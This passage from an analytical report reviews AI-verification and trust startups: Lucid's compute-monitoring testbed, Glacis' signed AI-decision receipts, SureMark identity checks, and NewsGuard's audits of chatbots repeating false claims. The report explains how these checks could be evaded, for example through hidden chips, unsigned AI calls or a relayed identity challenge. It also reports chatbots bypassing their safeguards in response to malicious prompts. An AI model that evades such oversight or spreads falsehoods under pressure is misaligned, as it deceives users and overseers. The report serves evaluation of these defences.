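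Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but large fleets would be much harder. If one comparison in 10,000 produced a false match, about ten other chips in a fleet of 100,000 could pass for any given chip.

### Lucid's plan for a public test

Lucid Computing plans to test several kinds of evidence together, on working machines and against a skilled opponent. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project inside a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. The first version would add monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 AI chips, and test three kinds of claim.

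| Claim to check | Planned evidence |
|---|---|
| Where the computing runs | An identity anchored in the server's hardware, which auditors can match to a physical location |
| How the operator uses it | A signed list of declared jobs, compared with measurements such as power and network use |
| Which model is loaded | Attestation by protected areas of the processors |

For example, an operator might claim that a cluster spent a month answering users' questions and did no training. A device inside the cluster would compare the declared jobs with the measurements and issue a signed receipt. An outsider could then check the claim without seeing customer data or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

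Lucid aims to estimate the amount of computing from power use with an error of 10% or less. An error of 10% equals the work of 1.6 chips in a group of 16, but in a cluster of 100,000 it would equal the work of 10,000, which could hide a substantial training run unless other evidence revealed it. Lucid also aims to detect when chips are moved without authorisation or network traffic exceeds approved limits, and to fix every high or critical vulnerability found in the test.

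The institute will design the attacks without showing Lucid its plan. The two will agree on publication rules before testing starts, and Lucid promises to publish the results even if its system fails. This separates testing from selling much more than AIUC does. Lucid still chose the claims and set the targets, though it has invited governments, AI laboratories and security researchers to suggest others.

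Lucid Computing acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that extending the system to 100,000 is an unsolved problem. The system also cannot check chips that an operator has not declared and fitted with Lucid's equipment. Better engineering inside the testbed wouldn't remove that limit, because even perfect records from one data centre don't show whether a secret one exists elsewhere. Governments would need another way to find hidden chips. A central chip registry, which IAPS suggests combining with location checks, could at least show them which chips to look for.

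### Signed receipts for AI decisions

A hospital could know which model ran and where without knowing whether anyone had checked the output. Jennifer Shannon, a psychiatrist and co-founder of the Seattle startup Glacis, has seen clinical notes in which AI note-taking software added prescriptions Shannon never made. Shannon wants to trace every step behind such an output, according to GeekWire's *Seattle startup Glacis brings longtime Microsoft leader aboard*. The article also lists Ralston's fund among the investors who have put $575,000 into Glacis, which is firmer evidence of the investment than Fundable's directory entry.

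Glacis' software sits between a customer's application and the AI model. It can either observe or intervene to enforce the customer's rules, and in both cases it creates a signed receipt of what happened. Glacis' *Sample receipt* uses a made-up case in which an AI system drafts a clinical note. The receipt identifies the model and the time. It also records that 14 rules ran and none was triggered, and that a check for patient data leaving the hospital's systems found none.

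The receipt contains hashes of the input and output instead of the text, which stays with the hospital. If a dispute arises, the hospital can produce the original note and an auditor can confirm that it matches the hash. Each receipt also includes a hash of the one before it, so if someone changed an old receipt, it would no longer match the hash in the next one. The software can combine receipts into an "evidence pack" with figures on how often each safety check ran and passed.

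Glacis' *Runtime Evidence* offers the receipts to regulated organisations, AI agent developers, and AI vendors whose customers want proof that safety checks run. GeekWire reported that Glacis had two pilot deals in healthcare, three more in the pipeline, and a waiting list for a $49-a-month plan covering up to 10,000 AI events.

Glacis advertises receipts that anyone can verify, and an independent witness has countersigned its sample receipt. But its Python developer kit does not yet offer outside witnessing, according to Glacis' documentation. The kit signs receipts on the customer's own system, and Glacis states that third parties cannot verify them. Because the customer holds the signing key, outsiders cannot independently confirm that the records are the original ones. These receipts also fall short of Glacis' own open standard, OVERT's *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust*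 (2026), under which "Self-attestation is not compliant."

Even a properly witnessed Glacis receipt proves less about the machine than Lucid's evidence is meant to prove. Lucid starts with the hardware so that a government or customer doesn't have to trust whoever runs the data centre. Glacis relies on software that the operator installs, and mainly helps a careful operator show that its safety checks ran. An AI call that bypasses this software leaves no receipt, and Lucid's checks similarly miss undeclared chips.

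A receipt also doesn't prove that the AI system was right. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft internet standard for similar records, explicitly makes no claim that a decision was correct or safe. If none of the hospital's 14 rules could detect an invented prescription, the receipt would accurately show that the note had passed every check.

Customers who want hardware-backed records of AI decisions may have an alternative to the standard Glacis uses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes an open standard that ties records of AI agents' activity to hardware attestation. Support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft could make it a serious competitor.

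## Which portfolio companies protect people from attacks, deception and biological threats?

Chimera Cybersecurity, SureMark and NewsGuard sell protection against hackers, impersonators and publishers of false news. Unlike Glacis or Lucid Computing, they can serve customers who don't run AI systems. Much of the harm they address would exist without AI. For example, criminals phoned bookkeepers and pretended to be their boss long before voice cloning was possible.

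### Chimera's automatic defence

Ralston says only that Chimera's AI-based defence of small businesses works in real time, and Superscout mentions only "advanced cybersecurity solutions". Chimera does not appear to have published what it monitors, what its software does without a person's approval, or any results.

Products of this type usually put a small program on each computer to report logins, newly opened programs and large file transfers. A model trained on normal activity and past attacks scores these events, and the software reacts to high scores. If a bookkeeper's computer started encrypting hundreds of files a minute at 3 a.m., the software might flag the activity as likely ransomware and cut the computer off from the network without waiting for an employee, who would probably respond too late.

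The need for speed therefore favours software that acts without human approval, but false alarms then do more harm. Suppose a firm of 20 people produces 10,000 events a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000. The firm would get about 365 false alarms a year, while it might suffer one serious attack or none. A large company pays analysts to sort through the alarms. In a small firm, requests for approval may go unanswered, but software that acts without approval may lock staff out of their accounts when there is no attack.

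A customer would need to know how many attacks Chimera stops in independent tests and how often it interrupts legitimate work. A program that disconnected every computer would stop nearly every attack, so the first figure means little without the second.

### How SureMark checks who is calling

SureMark uses digital signatures to verify people's identities and mark genuine material, rather than trying to detect deepfakes. The Grid's *SureMark Digital*, a directory profile, lists two products, SureCircle Identity Assurance for live conversations and Verified Web for published content. The first product's name contains Ralston's phrase "identity assurance", which makes Superscout's listing of SureMark more believable.

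Detectors look for flaws that AI leaves in a fake voice or video, and better AI leaves fewer of them. A signature avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the caller looks or sounds. As with Lucid's chips, a secret key produces the signature and a public key checks it.

SureMark must verify an applicant's identity before issuing a credential. Utah Valley University's *Combating AI Deepfakes in Elections* (2024) describes how this worked for political candidates. A candidate had to show control of their official social media accounts, and two prominent people in their network had to vouch for them.

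Now suppose a finance director gets a video call from someone who looks like the chief executive and wants an urgent transfer of $400,000. Both already hold credentials. The check then runs roughly as Replogle, in *How SureCircle Works*, describes it on SureMark's support site:

1. The finance director opens the SureCircle app and taps "Challenge" for the chief executive.
2. The real chief executive unlocks the app with a passcode or a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, and the secret key signs the challenge.
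3. The finance director sees a green tick with the chief executive's name and organisation, or a notice that the check failed.

The Grid puts the whole exchange at under 20 seconds. Replogle advises companies to enrol first the executives a fraudster could impersonate to authorise a payment, then the finance and IT staff who would carry out the order, then outsiders such as bankers, lawyers and important suppliers. That order is sensible, but a finance director cannot use the method to challenge a fraudster who poses as a supplier without a credential.

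The identity check also works only if the finance director presses the button. Fraudsters rely on urgency and rank, and a junior employee may not want to ask the boss for proof of identity. A company could require the check before every large payment, so that nobody has to decide whether to be suspicious.

A cleverer fraud might get past the check. SureCircle works alongside the phone or video service, so the green tick shows that the chief executive approved a challenge, but not that they are the person on the call. A fraudster could ring both people at once, pose as each to the other, and tell the real chief executive to expect a challenge. The finance director would then see a genuine green tick while talking to the fraudster. SureMark Digital could make this much harder by showing the person approving the challenge the reason for it, such as "transfer $400,000". Unless it does this or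 something similar, its claim in Apple's app store that its verification "can't be fooled" is too strong.

Verified Web applies the same keys to text, images, audio and video. The holder signs an item before publishing it, and viewers check it through a public registry or a browser extension that displays a badge. In 2024, SureMark and Utah Valley University offered the service free to candidates for Utah's four U.S. House seats and its open Senate seat.

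A missing badge proves little, because the candidate may have forgotten to sign, or an audience member may have filmed a real speech. A politician caught on tape saying something embarrassing has good reason not to sign the recording, and can then call it a fake. A signature can show that a candidate endorses a video, but not that the video is truthful or that the candidate never said something else.

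There is little evidence of how well these products work in practice. SureMark Digital cited "extensive testing by early users" when it launched its service for wealth managers in September 2025, and quoted two satisfied investment executives, but gave no figures. The university planned to study the Utah pilot until January 2025 and produce white papers. The most useful results would be how many voters installed the extension and how often they checked a signature, but neither number appears to be public. A firm could test SureCircle by staging fake calls to staff with and without the app and counting how many mock payments went through.

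### NewsGuard's ratings

SureMark can confirm who published an article, but a reader also needs to know whether that publisher is usually right. NewsGuard employs journalists to judge this. On the scale it has long used, a news site earns all or none of the points for each of nine criteria.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
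| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

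A site that keeps publishing falsehoods will usually fail NewsGuard's criteria for responsible reporting and corrections as well as its top criterion, which leaves the site with at most 47.5 points and a warning to readers. A site that failed only the top criterion would score 78, and NewsGuard calls sites with 75 to 99 points generally credible.

The last four criteria, worth 25 points, are fairly easy for anyone to check. The other 75 points require more judgement, for example about which articles to examine and when a misleading story becomes an egregious one. If political bias affects the ratings, it most likely affects those 75 points.

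Only Superscout lists NewsGuard as a portfolio company, and it would be an odd investment for this fund. NewsGuard was founded in 2018, seven years before the fund launched, and the fund's standard $10 million valuation cap suits a company that has barely started. Ralston's phrase "fact verification" would fit a younger company just as well. If the fund did invest in NewsGuard, it probably used different terms.

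### What the chatbot audits measure

NewsGuard also tests how often chatbots repeat false claims in the news. In August 2025, the ten leading chatbots did so 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains that the testers gave each chatbot three prompts for each of ten false claims. One prompt was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

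Euronews (2025) reported that Inflection's Pi gave false answers most often, at 57%, followed by Perplexity at 47%. ChatGPT and Meta's Llama were at 40%, Google's Gemini at 17% and Anthropic's Claude at 10%. Each chatbot received 30 prompts, so Claude gave three false answers and Gemini gave five. Luck could easily explain that gap, but could hardly explain the one between Claude's three and Pi's 17.

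The 35% also doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary user. A chatbot that answered every neutral and leading prompt correctly but complied with every malicious one would still score 33%. Malicious prompts belong in the test because propagandists use chatbots to write their material, but NewsGuard's headline figure combines this danger with the different danger of misleading an honest reader. Separate rates for the three kinds of prompt would be more useful.

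The rate had fallen to just over 28% by January 2026, when NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covered 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Grok, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. This may reflect real improvement, but each audit uses only ten claims, so an easier set could also lower the rate. The May edition tested the same 11 products, but NewsGuard gives its failure rates only to people who fill in a form.

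Chatbots did much better in a test that NPR designed with two NewsGuard researchers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on false stories pushed by China, Iran and Russia, and found more reason for caution about some search engines' AI summaries. The age of the stories may explain part of the difference. They first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so fact-checkers had had months to rebut some of them, whereas NewsGuard's own audits use claims in the month they are spreading. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* gives the same reason why repeating an audit later produces different results. The explanation is fair, but it also means that outsiders can't check an old audit by rerunning it and would need the original answers.

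NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results too, since its audit pages invite readers to ask about working with it. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three voice assistants for NewsGuard. When asked to voice false claims, ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ always declined. They concluded that access to accurate news sources can prevent such failures. That is plausible, but it also favors NewsGuard's business of rating news sources, and the three products differ in many other ways, including their safeguards. A better test would give one assistant the same prompts with and without access to those sources.

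### The fight over political bias

NewsGuard's ratings can cost a publisher money because some advertisers avoid sites with low scores. In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, who later became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. The next month, he claimed that NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". NewsGuard replies that it applies transparent, apolitical criteria and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

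Neither argument shows whether NewsGuard is biased. It could favour one side and still draw complaints from both, and conservative sites could score lower on average because the raters are biased or because the sites are less reliable. NewsGuard could test this by removing the names from a sample of articles and having people of different politics apply its criteria to them. If they agreed with its published judgements, the charge of bias would be much weaker.

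The FTC pursued the matter as a competition law issue. In May 2025, it demanded nearly all of NewsGuard's records, including journalists' notes. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then asked the agency in January 2026 to withdraw the demand and sued in February. It argued that the FTC was punishing it for speech that the First Amendment protects. The FTC denied that the demand was retaliation and, in March, refused to withdraw it.

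The FTC dropped the demand on 16 April, but it had already effectively barred the advertising group Omnicom from using NewsGuard's services, which could hurt NewsGuard more. The ban was a condition of approving Omnicom's merger with Interpublic, another advertising group. A settlement with Dentsu, WPP and Publicis then stopped those three groups from directing clients' money according to views about the accuracy of news, unless the client explicitly asks. NewsGuard can still sell its ratings to advertisers, but it has largely lost the agencies as a way to reach them.

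Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), a commentary strongly on NewsGuard's side, stresses that NewsGuard has less than 0.1% of the market for keeping advertisements away from unsuitable content. Such a small share makes it hard to see NewsGuard as a monopolist, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of collusion, because a small firm could help much larger ones coordinate a boycott. Advertisers that independently consult the same ratings have not colluded, so the FTC would still have to show that the firms agreed to a boycott.

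In April, Judge Dabney Friedrich denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the FTC, because the company had not shown irreparable harm. She did not decide whether the FTC had violated the Constitution. NewsGuard appealed and argued in a June brief that the investigation restricts its speech by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges have since questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm, but they do not appear to have ruled.

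### Biothreats, forecasting and negotiation

Ralston has not named any of the fund's biothreat companies, and the directories list none. The fund's interest dates from its first months, when the notes to Ralston's June 2025 interview on Metacast listed biosafety among the main areas for innovation. One kind of biosecurity work gives early warning of new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in sewage every week and looking for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. Another screens orders for synthetic DNA so that a supplier does not unknowingly send someone part of a dangerous virus. Ralston has not said which kind the fund supports.

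There is even less evidence that the fund has invested in forecasting or negotiation tools. Ralston did not mention either when describing the fund's investments in late 2025, and neither Superscout nor Fundable names a company that builds such tools.
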